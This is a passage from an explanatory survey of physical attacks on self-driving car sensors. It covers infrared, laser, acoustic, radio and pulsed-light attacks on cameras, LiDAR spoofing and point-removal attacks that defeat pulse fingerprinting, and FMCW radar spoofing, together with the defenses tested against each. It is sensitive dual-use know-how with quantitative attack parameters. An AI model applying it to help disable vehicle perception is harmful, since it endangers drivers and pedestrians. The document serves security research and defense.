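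Kühr and colleagues then ran the same footage through ten other models. Most recognized the stop sign at 5 meters, but the majority failed at greater distances. A car traveling at 30 mph could not stop in time if it recognized the sign only at 5 meters. The detector Faster R-CNN was an exception, missing the sign in only one of eight combinations of pattern and distance.

The team tested the attack while driving toward the speed-limit sign in an indoor parking lot, starting 30 meters away and going no faster than 10 km/h. Over five runs, seven classifiers misclassified the sign in 23% to 98% of frames. The researchers used their own camera and did not test a car's built-in system, which might have stored an earlier correct reading.

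The classifiers most often gave the label "No Vehicles" (a sign with a red ring around a blank center), which the researchers had not chosen. Karame, Zielinski and colleagues (2026) note in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that almost all earlier infrared attacks could cause only an arbitrary error. By projecting infrared patterns from a transparent film onto the object, they could also make a model give a label of their choice.

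The spinning display doesn't work in daylight because the camera records the full pattern only if its exposure lasts for at least one turn of the display, and exposures in bright light are much shorter. In night tests with car headlights, the attack usually worked better at close range. At 15 and 20 meters, the wedges blurred and one classifier's error rate for the stop sign fell below 8%. The attack also weakened when the team deliberately put the display in a poor position on the stop sign, with the two main classifiers making errors in about 5% of frames or fewer at 5 and 10 meters.

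The infrared filter is a very effective countermeasure. When Kühr and colleagues filmed the display using the same type of chip, the error rate was 100% without the filter and zero with it. But carmakers cannot easily add filters to cars already on the road, and a filter takes away light that a night camera needs. It also does not stop attacks that use visible light. The team built a visible version of the display, and its blue, cyan and magenta disks disguised the stop sign in every frame at all four distances. People could see those disks, although the spinning display looks transparent when its lights are off.

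Kühr and colleagues also wrote software that looks for the magenta fringe around overexposed areas. It detected between 55% and 99% of attacked images, depending on the test, and raised two false alarms in about 27,000 normal images. The color of the fringe varies between chips, so engineers would have to adapt the software to each camera.

### Lasers and flicker against row-by-row exposure

Most vehicle cameras use CMOS chips, which commonly expose the image one row at a time, a method called a rolling shutter. If a light flickers fast enough, some rows collect its light and others do not, leaving stripes across the picture. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) calls this an inherent vulnerability of CMOS chips. An attacker can use the stripes to hide an object or change its apparent color. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* cites work by Yan and others in which a laser aimed at the camera controlled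 the perceived color of a traffic light. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses stripes against traffic signs.

Making a red light appear green to the camera is a dangerous targeted attack, but it is difficult to carry out on a moving car. The colored stripe has to fall on the image rows that contain the traffic light, and those rows change as the car approaches. The attacker also has to keep a narrow beam on a small lens. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) compared several rolling-shutter attacks and found that all of them required the attacker to study the particular camera first, and some also required exact synchronization with it. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), which presents a real-time defense against laser attacks on cameras, reports that earlier laser attacks needed constant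 adjustment.

A chip with a global shutter exposes every row at the same time, so flickering light brightens or darkens the whole frame instead of leaving stripes. A strong laser can still blind the camera. Randomizing the exposure times of a rolling shutter makes it harder for an attacker to place a stripe on a chosen object, but stray stripes may still spoil the image.

### Sound that moves the picture

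A camera's image stabilizer relies on a motion sensor, and sound at certain frequencies can make that sensor register movement that did not occur. The stabilizer then corrects for the false movement and blurs the image. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* cites an attack by Ji and others in which ultrasound blurred a car camera's images enough to severely degrade object detection.

*Giving AI a Headache* (2026) tested a wider range of pitches on an ordinary camera that fed live footage to YOLOv11, a recent object detector. It found that sound can also cause vibrations the stabilizer cannot correct, and that the resulting distortions can mislead the detector. The attacker has little control over which mistake the detector makes.

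*Banshee* (2026) used sound in a targeted attack that made drones following a moving object switch to the wrong one. These drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorized mount that keeps the view steady. The attack plans a sequence of sounds using two models, one of how the gimbal responds to sound and one of how the tracking software follows an object. The sounds move the gimbal in ways that cause the software to track a different object. This works only if the real gimbal moves much as the model predicts.

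Better mounting can reduce the sound that reaches the motion sensor. *Giving AI a Headache* reports that camera developers have not examined the wider range of pitches attackers could use, so a mount that absorbs road vibration may still let some of those pitches through. A camera without a stabilizer avoids the false corrections, but its images blur more on rough roads.

### Radio interference during readout

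While the circuits in a camera's image sensor read out each pixel's brightness, they can pick up radio waves like an antenna, which adds a false signal to the real one.

How much control an attacker has over the image depends on the type of chip. With CCD chips, an older design still common in scientific and industrial cameras, an attacker can draw in the image almost pixel by pixel. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) includes an image made to show this effect, with a false white car. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) found the weakness in several CCD designs but not in the CMOS devices it tested, and attributed it to the basic structure of CCD chips.

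That result was reassuring because cars typically use CMOS cameras, but later studies showed that radio interference can disturb CMOS chips too. *Rainbow Artifacts* warns that an attacker might obscure a red traffic light this way. Hiding a light takes much less control over the image than drawing a convincing car, so interference with a CMOS camera could be dangerous even if it only damages the image.

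Metal shielding and filtered wiring weaken radio interference. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) aims to detect it with little computing power. A vehicle that detects the interference can disregard the damaged image, but it still has to get the missing information from another source.

### Pulsed light against merged exposures

A single exposure often cannot capture both a sunlit road and the inside of a tunnel. Many cameras therefore use a form of high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which merges a short exposure for the bright areas with a longer one for the dark areas. The merge relies on the lighting staying the same across the exposures. Engineers already knew that flickering LED lights can violate this condition, and Domeke and colleagues violated it deliberately with a pulsing lamp.

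Their model gives the amount of light that the lamp adds to each exposure:

$$Q_b = E \int_{W_b} p(t)\,dt, \qquad E \propto \frac{P\,g(\theta)}{r^2}$$

Here $Q_b$ is the light added to exposure $b$, $W_b$ is the period when that exposure collects light, and $p(t)$ is the lamp's brightness over time, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). $E$, the strength of the light when it reaches the camera, depends on the lamp's power $P$, its distance $r$ from the camera, and a factor $g(\theta)$ that falls as the lamp turns away from the camera.

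A pulsing lamp can create inconsistencies between the exposures that a camera merges into one picture. In one commercial chip, the exposures last about 0.8, 6 and 50 milliseconds, so the longest may catch several pulses while the shortest catches none. Merging these inconsistent exposures produces errors that differ between cameras. A steady lamp does not cause this problem because it adds light in proportion to the length of each exposure, as the rest of the scene does. The attacker does not need to know how a camera merges its exposures or to synchronize the lamp exactly.

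The team first tested seven cameras in a room with little other light, from 2 meters away. To separate the effect of the pulses from that of ordinary glare, they compared the attack with a steady light and with irregular flashing. The table shows the share of frames that were at least 80% darker than in each comparison:

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with irregular flashing |
|---|---|---|
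| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no merging) | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% |

The Wyze security camera gives the clearest evidence that timing matters. Steady light and irregular flashing both made its picture much brighter, while the attack left it slightly darker than with no lamp. In all ten trials of the attack, the camera responded by turning on its own spotlight or infrared light, which it never did with the other two.

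Even in the camera that does not merge exposures, 27% to 30% of frames became at least 50% darker under attack than in the comparisons. Strong flashing can evidently disturb a camera without HDR merging, so merging may not account for all the damage in the other cameras.

Domeke and colleagues also tested a parked car fitted with a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. They aimed the lamp straight at the camera from 3 meters in front of it. The area around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, and in the worst frame the contrast between the cone and its background fell by 91%. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian instead became brighter, with glare around them, so the attacker could not choose how the lamp would distort the image.

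OpenPilot normally displayed a green path when the way was clear and a red one when an object blocked it, but during the attack it displayed neither. The researchers had no access to the software's internal decisions, so they could not tell whether it had failed to detect the objects or how it would have driven.

Distance and daylight severely limit the attack. In simulation, its effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 meters, and in daylight the attack changed the image's brightness by less than about 8% even at the closest range. In the iPhone tests, the change in brightness fell by about four-fifths when the lamp moved from 2 to 8 meters away, and by about a third when it pointed 10° off target. Ambient light of 27 lux, about the level of a brightly lit street, reduced the change by nine-tenths compared with darkness. At 30 mph, a car covers the 3 meters used in the OpenPilot test in less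 than a quarter of a second, so a roadside lamp would have very little time to work at that range, though a lamp on a vehicle just ahead would have longer.

As a defense, Domeke and colleagues proposed checking the brightness of each exposure and discarding any that doesn't fit before merging the rest. They tested this on simulated night scenes with three exposures, adding false light only to the longest. The check found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and never rejected a clean one. The typical error in the image's brightness fell from 60% to 13%. The unoptimized program took 109 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 1.5 meters.

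The test did not cover attacks that corrupt several exposures. A harmless change in lighting, such as oncoming headlights, might also cause the software to discard a good exposure. Usually only the camera's manufacturer can add this check, because commercial cameras do not give other software access to the separate exposures. Domeke and colleagues also suggest slightly randomizing the timing of the exposures, but did not test this. Some newer chips use pixels of different sensitivity to capture bright and dark areas simultaneously. This removes the time gap that the pulsing-lamp attack relies on, though glare can still affect these chips.

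## False and erased laser returns in LiDAR

A LiDAR calculates the distance to an object from the time a laser pulse takes to return:

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the time between sending the pulse and receiving its echo. The division by two accounts for the return trip. An object 20 meters away returns an echo after about 133 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). If another laser sends a pulse into the receiver 100 nanoseconds before that echo, and the LiDAR accepts it, the calculated distance is 5 meters. The object appears 15 meters nearer than it is.

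A LiDAR generally keeps the strongest peak it receives in each measurement. An attacker's false pulse is often stronger than the real echo because it comes straight from a laser, while the echo has scattered off a surface and lost most of its strength. The LiDAR places each point along the direction in which it fired its own pulse, so the attacker can move a point nearer or farther but not sideways. The attacker has to change many neighboring points to create or hide a whole object.

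### From relayed pulses to false cars

In the 2015 study that also blinded a camera, Petit and colleagues created false points by receiving a LiDAR's pulses and sending them back to it. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) explain this method's limits in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, a comparison of nine LiDARs from the 2024 NDSS security conference. A relay can't return a pulse before receiving it, so the false points always appear farther away than the attacker's device and in the same direction. The car would have more reason to brake for the device than for the false object behind it.

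To make a false point appear closer to the LiDAR than the attacker's device is, the attacker has to send a pulse before the LiDAR's own pulse reaches that device. Researchers did this in 2017 to a LiDAR that fired in a fixed pattern, which let them predict its next pulse and time theirs to match. They produced only about 10 false points, while a real car just ahead returns about 2,000.

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) found that the machine learning in the object detector made it hard to create a false object with spoofed pulses alone. Because they could spoof only a small number of points, they computed the best positions for them, much as other researchers compute the pixels of a sticker. The attack was white-box and used about 60 points. It made Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, detect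 an obstacle 2 to 8 meters ahead, according to the survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021). Another survey, *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), gives the success rate as 75%.

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) described an attack that no longer required knowledge of the detector. Detectors have to recognize cars that are far away or partly hidden, even though these return few points. The researchers copied such a sparse set of points to a position just ahead of the vehicle, where a real car would return far more. According to the project's website, *The Phantom of LiDAR-based Perception*, 60 points were enough to fool three kinds of detector about 80% of the time. As a defense, software can check for objects with too few points for their position. Such consistency checks are discussed later.

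Sato and colleagues improved the attack equipment, raising the number of false points to more than 6,000. This was enough to reproduce the whole outline of a nearby car or person, so they no longer needed to exploit a weakness in the detector. It also undermined defenses that assume a false object will be sparse or crude.

However, the team could draw a shape of their choice on only one of the seven LiDARs on which they measured injection. This was the Velodyne VLP-16, a 2016 model that almost all the earlier studies had also used. A slightly later Velodyne model fires two lasers at once, and a false pulse hits both receivers, so the false points appear in pairs at the same distance. The five newer models had features that prevented the attacker from predicting the pulses.

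### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Manufacturers introduced those features to stop LiDARs on neighboring vehicles from interfering with each other, and security was a side benefit.

Some newer LiDARs randomly vary the time between pulses. An attacker can still send false pulses, but cannot choose how far away each false point appears. Among the LiDARs that Sato and colleagues measured, random timing could shift a false point by up to 5 meters in one model and up to 191 meters in another.

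Pulse fingerprinting instead marks each measurement. The Hesai XT32 sends its pulses in pairs and varies the gap between the two. The LiDAR apparently accepts an echo only if the echo has the same gap. The team inferred this from the pulses because the manufacturer has not published the details.

Neither random timing nor fingerprinting reliably stops false objects. A simulation tested random timing with one detector design trained on five different sets of driving data. The success rate of injecting a car fell from 88% to an average of 10% for the version in Apollo, but stayed at 100% for the version trained on nuScenes. The nuScenes version could recognize a car from as few as 10 points, so scattering most of the false points made no difference. The XT32's fingerprint let about 100 false points through by chance, which was enough to fool most detectors. Reducing the false car to 100 points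 lowered the average success rate by only 3%.

A detector that recognizes a car from 10 points is easy to fool with a false car, but hiding a real car from it is hard. In the study, the versions trained on nuScenes and on data from the ride company Lyft were the easiest to fool with false objects and the hardest to hide real ones from. Those trained by Apollo and on data from Waymo, a robotaxi company, had the opposite weakness. Changing the detector's sensitivity therefore cannot solve both problems.

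#### Erasing objects without predicting the pulses

The first removal attack shone a strong, continuous laser into the receiver, which hid a metal plate about 40 centimeters wide for less than four seconds. A later attack moved an object's points to within about a meter of the LiDAR, where most models discard readings as unreliable. This erased about 4,000 points, enough to hide a pedestrian. But the attack relied on predicting the LiDAR's pulses, so it failed against the newer LiDARs.

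Sato and colleagues then developed high-frequency removal, which doesn't require predicting the LiDAR's pulse timing. The attacker sends pulses more often than the LiDAR does, so at least one arrives during every measurement. Although the attack looks like jamming, the LiDAR accepts these pulses as real echoes and places the object's points at random distances, which destroys the object's shape. In an outdoor test, the attack hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than 10 seconds.

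The team measured how many points the attack removed from seven LiDARs. For four of them, it also simulated a car running Apollo as it approached a stationary sedan at 40 km/h. The simulation erased points at the measured rates once the car came within a set distance of the sedan.

| LiDAR | Protection | Points removed in the attacked area | Crashes when the attack began at 15 m | Crashes when the attack began at 18 m |
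|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | Neither feature | 78% | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Neither feature | 72% | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 25% | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 80% | Not simulated | Not simulated |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 91% | Not simulated | Not simulated |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 44% | Not simulated | Not simulated |
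| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprint | 2% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Two of the figures for removed points are misleading. The Helios has an unusually tall field of view, but the attack worked about as well in the part where cars and people appear as it did on other models. The OS1-32 lost only 28 points in total because it uses a different wavelength from the attack laser. An attacker with a matching laser might remove more.

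Timing mattered more than the exact share of points removed. When the attack began at 10 meters, the car crashed in only one of 40 runs, presumably because it had already detected the sedan and started to brake. When the attack began at 18 meters, the car crashed every time unless its LiDAR used a fingerprint. The detector sometimes briefly detected the sedan during the attack, but lost it too soon to prevent the crash.

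At this point pulse fingerprinting looked like an effective defense against removal. It lasted about a year.

### The road tests at 60 km/h

Many of the same researchers then tried to attack a car moving at ordinary speeds. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, NDSS 2025) describes the tests. Earlier tests on moving targets had worked at speeds of at most 5 km/h and distances of at most 15 meters. The new equipment tracked the LiDAR automatically from up to 110 meters away and cost about $14,000, most of it for general laboratory instruments and a laptop.

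The team also found a way past the fingerprint. Suppose the LiDAR accepts any pair of pulses whose gap falls within a tolerance of total width $T_\alpha$, and the attacker's pulses arrive at intervals of $T_A$. The chance that a false pair matches is then roughly

$$P(\text{match}) = \min\left(1, \frac{T_\alpha}{T_A}\right)$$

If false pulses arrive often enough, some pair will always have an acceptable gap, whatever gap the LiDAR uses. The laser could not sustain such a rate without losing power, so the attack concentrated its pulses on the times when the LiDAR was scanning the object to be hidden. The attack was gray-box because the attacker had to know roughly when the scan would reach that object.

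In stationary tests, the ordinary attack removed at most about 20% of points from two LiDARs with fingerprints, the XT32 and the Hesai AT128. The adapted attack removed 96% and 100%, respectively. A third fingerprinted model, the Livox Mid-360, had such a loose tolerance that the ordinary attack defeated it.

#### What the LiDAR recorded

For the road tests, the team used a straight, flat private road. A person drove the car, which carried a LiDAR on its roof. A pedestrian stood two meters to the side of the lane, 10 meters from the attack device. The researchers drove past four times at each of six speeds and ran the recorded point clouds through a detector. They used the ordinary high-frequency attack on the Horizon and the adapted one on the AT128. The results at 60 km/h were:

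| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: detected without attack | Horizon: attack success | AT128: detected without attack | AT128: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 32% | 27% |

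In the Horizon tests, the attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 meters away, and it was no less effective at higher speeds. Without the attack, the detector always found the pedestrian from 10 to 40 meters, so the attack clearly caused the misses.

The AT128 result is harder to interpret. Sato and colleagues say the success rate dropped to 50% because their device sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light and then did not fire. But even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian only about half the time between 10 and 40 meters, so the success rates at those distances are weak evidence of how much the attack added. The clearest evidence against fingerprinting comes from beyond 50 meters and from the stationary tests. In one stationary test, the attack hid a real car from an XT32 98% of the time over 15 seconds.

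The team chose 20 meters because that is the braking distance at 60 km/h, which does not include the distance the car covers before the brakes engage. If the software takes half a second to detect a pedestrian and begin braking, the car travels another 8 meters, so it needs to detect the pedestrian from at least 28 meters away. If it first detects the pedestrian at 20 meters, it will still be moving at about 39 km/h when it reaches them. On the Horizon, the attack was still hiding the pedestrian most of the time at that point.

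The team also injected a false wall in front of the moving car, using the VLP-32c because the attack needs a LiDAR with predictable timing. When the car drove at 60 km/h, the wall averaged about 1,000 points at 20 to 30 meters and fewer at other distances. Like a fake road sign, a false wall may need to appear only briefly, and a few scans may be enough to make the car brake hard.

#### What happened when software drove

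The 60 km/h results don't show how a self-driving car would have responded, because a person was driving. The researchers ran separate closed-loop tests with a small development vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving stack. The vehicle stopped 7 meters short of an inflatable mock car when there was no attack, but under attack it failed to detect the mock car and drove into it. In another test, the vehicle stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack lasted.

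The removal test was run at about 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities, and the injection test at 15 km/h. Both used the VLP-32c, which has neither random timing nor a fingerprint. The vehicle's detector grouped nearby points into objects without using a neural network. The tests show that erased points can make a vehicle crash under software control, but no test combined a newer LiDAR, road speed and software control. Sato and colleagues think a crash under those combined conditions is very likely feasible. They also note that commercial robotaxis may have other defenses, and they told several companies about the weakness before publishing.

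Both tests relied on LiDAR to detect obstacles. A camera might have seen the mock car, but whether that would have helped depends on how the software combines the two sensors. LiDAR attacks can also falsify a vehicle's estimated position. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used false points to mislead software that locates a vehicle by matching successive scans.

### Radio interference and objects shaped to evade LiDAR

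A LiDAR's circuits, like a camera's, can pick up radio waves. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) aimed radio interference at five commercial LiDARs and produced four effects.

The weakest effect was an error of up to 10 centimeters in the measured distance. The team could also make points disappear or move far from their true positions, and it hid an object from 5 meters away without precise aim. It added more than 16,000 false points to a VLP-16's point cloud, and controlled where they appeared, by shaping the interference to resemble an echo inside the receiving circuit.

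The fourth effect exploited a safety feature. A LiDAR monitors its own temperature, power supply and motor, and can shut itself down if it finds a serious fault. A stuck motor, for example, could leave the laser pointing at someone's eye. Interference with the sensor that tracks the LiDAR's rotation created a false fault that shut down two of the LiDARs, the VLP-16 and the Robosense RS-M1. They stayed off after the interference stopped, until someone restarted them. Checking the laser pulses could not prevent this attack, because it does not involve them.

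The attacker must know the LiDAR model and have tested a similar one beforehand, but doesn't need to know the driving software. The attack's main weakness is its five-meter range, far shorter than the laser attack's 110 meters, although an attacker could also follow the victim in another car or wait beside a red light. The team ran only feasibility tests on moving targets.

An attacker can mislead LiDAR without sending a false signal, by changing the scene it scans. Stickers rarely work, because LiDAR measures shape and distance. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, an early study of the problem, points out that patterns designed for images cannot easily alter a three-dimensional scan. An attacker can instead compute an object shape whose returned points mislead the detector. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* describes one such object,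 which researchers placed on a vehicle's roof. It hid the whole vehicle from LiDAR detection 80% of the time, even though the LiDAR still received echoes from the rest of the vehicle.

*Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) reviews 19 physical attacks on LiDAR perception, including some that use reflective objects. A mirror-like surface can send a pulse away from the LiDAR, which then receives no echo from that spot. Unlike an attacker's laser, shaped and reflective objects need no power, tracking or timing. Random pulse timing and fingerprints don't protect against them, because every echo is genuine. A defense needs either a detector that can handle unusual shapes or another sensor that can detect the object.

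### Defenses inside the LiDAR

Random timing is the protection against false pulses with the fewest drawbacks. Sato and colleagues recommend it for all future LiDARs because it makes injection much harder against most detectors without shortening the LiDAR's range or increasing the risk to people's eyes. It cannot stop high-frequency removal, which works no matter when the LiDAR fires.

A more complex fingerprint would make accidental matches rarer, but adding pulses shortens the LiDAR's range. Eye safety limits the total laser power, so a LiDAR that sends $N$ pulses per measurement can give each one only $1/N$ of the power. The range then falls to roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its original value, or about half with four pulses.

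#### A second random feature

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) found a way to make the fingerprint more complex without adding a third pulse. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* describes a LiDAR chip that varies both the gap between the two pulses and their relative strength. The chip accepts an echo only if both of these conditions hold:

$$|g' - g| \le a, \qquad |s' - s| \le b$$

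Here $g$ is the gap between the two pulses when the LiDAR sends them, and $g'$ is the gap when it receives them. The ratio of the pulses' strengths is $s$ when sent and $s'$ when received, and $a$ and $b$ are the tolerances. The LiDAR can use the ratio to recognize its own pulses because both follow the same path and hit the same object, so they weaken by the same proportion. A distant pedestrian returns a much fainter pair than a nearby one, but with the same ratio.

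An example with made-up numbers shows why the second feature helps. Suppose a false pair has a 10% chance of matching the gap and, independently, a 10% chance of matching the ratio. It then has a 1% chance of matching both. The attacker sends many pairs, however, and needs only one to match. As with fake road signs, the probability of at least one success is $1 - (1 - p)^n$, here for $n$ independent pairs that each have a chance $p$ of matching:

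| False pairs during one measurement | Fingerprint uses the gap only | Fingerprint uses the gap and the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

The second feature makes a large difference against 20 pairs and a smaller one against 100. An attacker who can send pulses faster regains some of the ability the defense removed, as with the first fingerprint. Real pulses would not be fully independent, so the actual figures could be better or worse.

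In the team's experiment, a high-frequency attack erased a pedestrian 40 meters away when the LiDAR had no fingerprint, and none of the LiDAR's measurements were correct. With the two-part fingerprint, 73% of the measurements were correct, and the pedestrian reappeared in the point cloud.

The researchers ran this check on recorded data after the attack, rather than on the chip during it. They had scanned the scene twice, indoors, with the laser at two different strengths. They still have to show that the chip can vary the pulses and check them within a single measurement. They also compared the new fingerprint only with no fingerprint, so they did not measure how much the ratio adds to a fingerprint based on the gap alone. The team did not try the adapted attack that had defeated the older fingerprints. A relay like the one from 2015 would also remain a problem, because it returns the LiDAR's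 own pulses with the fingerprint intact.

#### Recovering the real echo

Fingerprinting tries to reject false pulses before they become points. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (April 2026), Yoshida, Sato and colleagues instead looked for the real echo in data that a LiDAR normally throws away. The receiver records light over the whole measurement period, producing what is called the full waveform. The LiDAR picks a peak from it and discards the rest. Under attack, it usually picks a false pulse, but the weaker real echo is still in the waveform.

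Many modern LiDARs measure several points at the same time, which helps distinguish the attacker's signal from real echoes. The attacker's beam is wider than the LiDAR, so it produces the same pattern in all the receivers. Real echoes arrive at different times because they come from different surfaces. PULSAR-Net is a neural network trained to recognize the shared pattern and remove it. The LiDAR can then pick a peak from what remains.

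In simulated attacks on nuScenes scenes, with five lasers firing together, PULSAR-Net put 86% of points within half a meter of their true distance, compared with 38% for simply subtracting the average of the simultaneous waveforms and 3% with no defense. When only one laser fired at a time, the network still placed 68% of points correctly, but detectors found almost no objects in the result, so the method depends on comparing receivers.

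The team then attacked a real LiDAR that it had developed with a major supplier. Although the network was trained only on simulated attacks, it restored 92% of the erased vehicles in stationary tests and 73% when vehicles were moving at up to about 30 km/h. In the stationary tests, a detector that had detected almost nothing under attack worked about as well after the restoration as it did with no attack.

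These results are better than the fingerprint's in one respect, because the attack and the recovered data both came from a working sensor, including on the road. But the researchers did not analyze how often the network creates nonexistent objects during driving, which could cause needless braking. They suggest turning the network on only after another program detects an attack. It processed about 32 scans per second on a powerful graphics card, fast enough for a driving stack that processes 10 to 20. Carmakers would also need LiDAR manufacturers to provide the full waveform. An attacker who could aim a different beam at each receiver would defeat the comparison, though this would be extremely difficult to do from a distance to a moving LiDAR.

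#### Changing the way LiDAR measures distance

Frequency-modulated LiDAR sends a continuous beam whose frequency changes steadily, instead of timing separate pulses. The sensor mixes the returning light with light from the same laser. The farther the returning light has traveled, the more the two frequencies differ, so the difference gives the distance. Light from another laser generally does not mix with the beam in the same way, so the receiver largely ignores it.

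Nonaka and colleagues say frequency-modulated LiDAR has some inherent resistance to spoofing but consider it too complex and expensive for most cars. The comparison of nine LiDARs did not include one of these sensors, so it did not measure how well they resist an attacker who tailors a signal to them. Frequency modulation alone does not make a sensor immune, since most car radars also use it to measure distance and researchers have spoofed those.

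## False echoes in radar and ultrasonic sensors

Most car radars measure distance by frequency modulation, like the LiDAR just described. They transmit a continuous signal that sweeps upward in frequency. Emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings use these measurements, so a false or missing echo can affect when a car brakes.

### Distance from frequency, speed from phase

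Engineers call one upward sweep a chirp. Its slope, $S$, is the rate at which the frequency rises. The echo from an object at distance $R$ returns after a time $2R/c$, where $c$ is the speed of light. By then the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, so the echo is lower than the outgoing signal. The radar combines the two signals and measures the difference between them, called the beat frequency:

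$$f = \frac{2RS}{c}$$

With a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond, the radar's frequency rises by 10 MHz in the third of a microsecond that an echo takes to return from an object 50 meters away. A beat frequency of 10 MHz therefore corresponds to 50 meters, and each extra megahertz adds 5 meters.

To measure speed, the radar compares many chirps, often 256 in a batch called a frame. If the object moves between two chirps, the second echo returns at a different phase, or point in the wave's cycle:

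$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{4\pi v T}{\lambda}$$

Here $v$ is the object's speed toward or away from the radar, $T$ is the time between chirps and $\lambda$ is the wavelength, about 3.9 millimeters for a 77 GHz car radar. A car approaching at 10 meters per second moves 0.2 millimeters in 20 microseconds, which shortens the round trip by about a tenth of a wavelength and changes the phase by 37°. The radar similarly finds the object's direction from phase differences between its receiving antennas.

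The result is a grid with a signal strength for every combination of distance and speed. Ground clutter and noise vary across the grid, so many radars use a threshold that varies too. They report an object in a cell only if its strength $P$ is well above the average of the surrounding cells:

$$P > \alpha \, \bar{P}_{\text{nearby}}$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets how many false alarms the radar tolerates.

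### What a false signal can change

If an attacker 50 meters away receives the chirp from the example and sends it back 2 MHz higher, the beat frequency falls from 10 MHz to 8 MHz and the object appears at 40 meters. If the attacker sends it back 2 MHz lower, the object appears at 60 meters. The LiDAR relay described earlier could only add delay, so its false points always appeared farther away than the device. A radar relay can also make an object appear nearer than the device, without predicting the next chirp.

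Generating new chirps is harder for an attacker, because the chirps must have the right slope and arrive at the right moment. A timing error of 20 nanoseconds moves the false object by 3 meters.

The false speed also has to match the false distance. If an object gets 1 meter closer every tenth of a second, its measured speed should be 10 meters per second, and tracking software could reject an object whose readings don't match. In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov and Wool (2021) controlled both readings with a single rogue radar. They made the victim radar detect one vehicle that seemed to make an emergency stop and another that seemed to accelerate, both with speeds that matched their changing distances.

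Power favors the attacker. A radar signal spreads out on its way to an object, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, while an attacker's signal makes only one trip:

$$P_{\text{echo}} \propto \frac{\sigma}{R^4}, \qquad P_{\text{false}} \propto \frac{1}{R_a^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ describes how strongly the object reflects radar, and $R_a$ is the attacker's distance. Doubling both distances cuts the echo to a sixteenth but the attacker's signal only to a quarter. The attacker's signal can easily be too strong, so an attacker who wants a convincing false car has to reduce it to what a real car would return.

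An attacker can use the varying threshold to hide objects. Suppose a radar reports an object only when the signal in a cell is at least 10 times the average of its neighbors. If the neighbors average 2 units, the threshold is 20 and the radar reports an echo of 100. If false signals raise that average to 15, the threshold becomes 150 and the radar no longer reports the same echo.

Direction is harder to falsify because the antennas respond to where the signal actually comes from. A single transmitter can therefore place false objects only along its own line of sight. *Who is in Control?* (Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) gets around this limit by considering several attackers working together from the roadside.

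### Transmitters that move or hide cars

Yan, Xu and Liu (2016) jammed and spoofed the radar, ultrasonic sensors and cameras of driver-assistance systems, and presented the work at the DEF CON hacker conference as *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*. Their project page, USSLab's *Securing Sensors of Self-Driving Vehicles*, reports tests in the laboratory and outdoors on a Tesla Model S. Using off-the-shelf hardware, the researchers caused what they called "blindness and malfunction". They concluded that such attacks could lead to crashes, though they did not cause one.

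Research on radar attacks then progressed more slowly than work on cameras and LiDAR. A camera attack may need only a printer and a public recognition model. Car radars use very high frequencies, fast internal clocks and protections against noise, so an attacker needs specialized equipment to imitate them. Ordean and Garcia, in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022), explain that these obstacles had largely confined experiments to simulations or devices wired together. Komissarov and Wool, for example, connected their two devices with 15 meters of cable. Ordean and Garcia instead attacked a 77 GHz automotive radar through the air.

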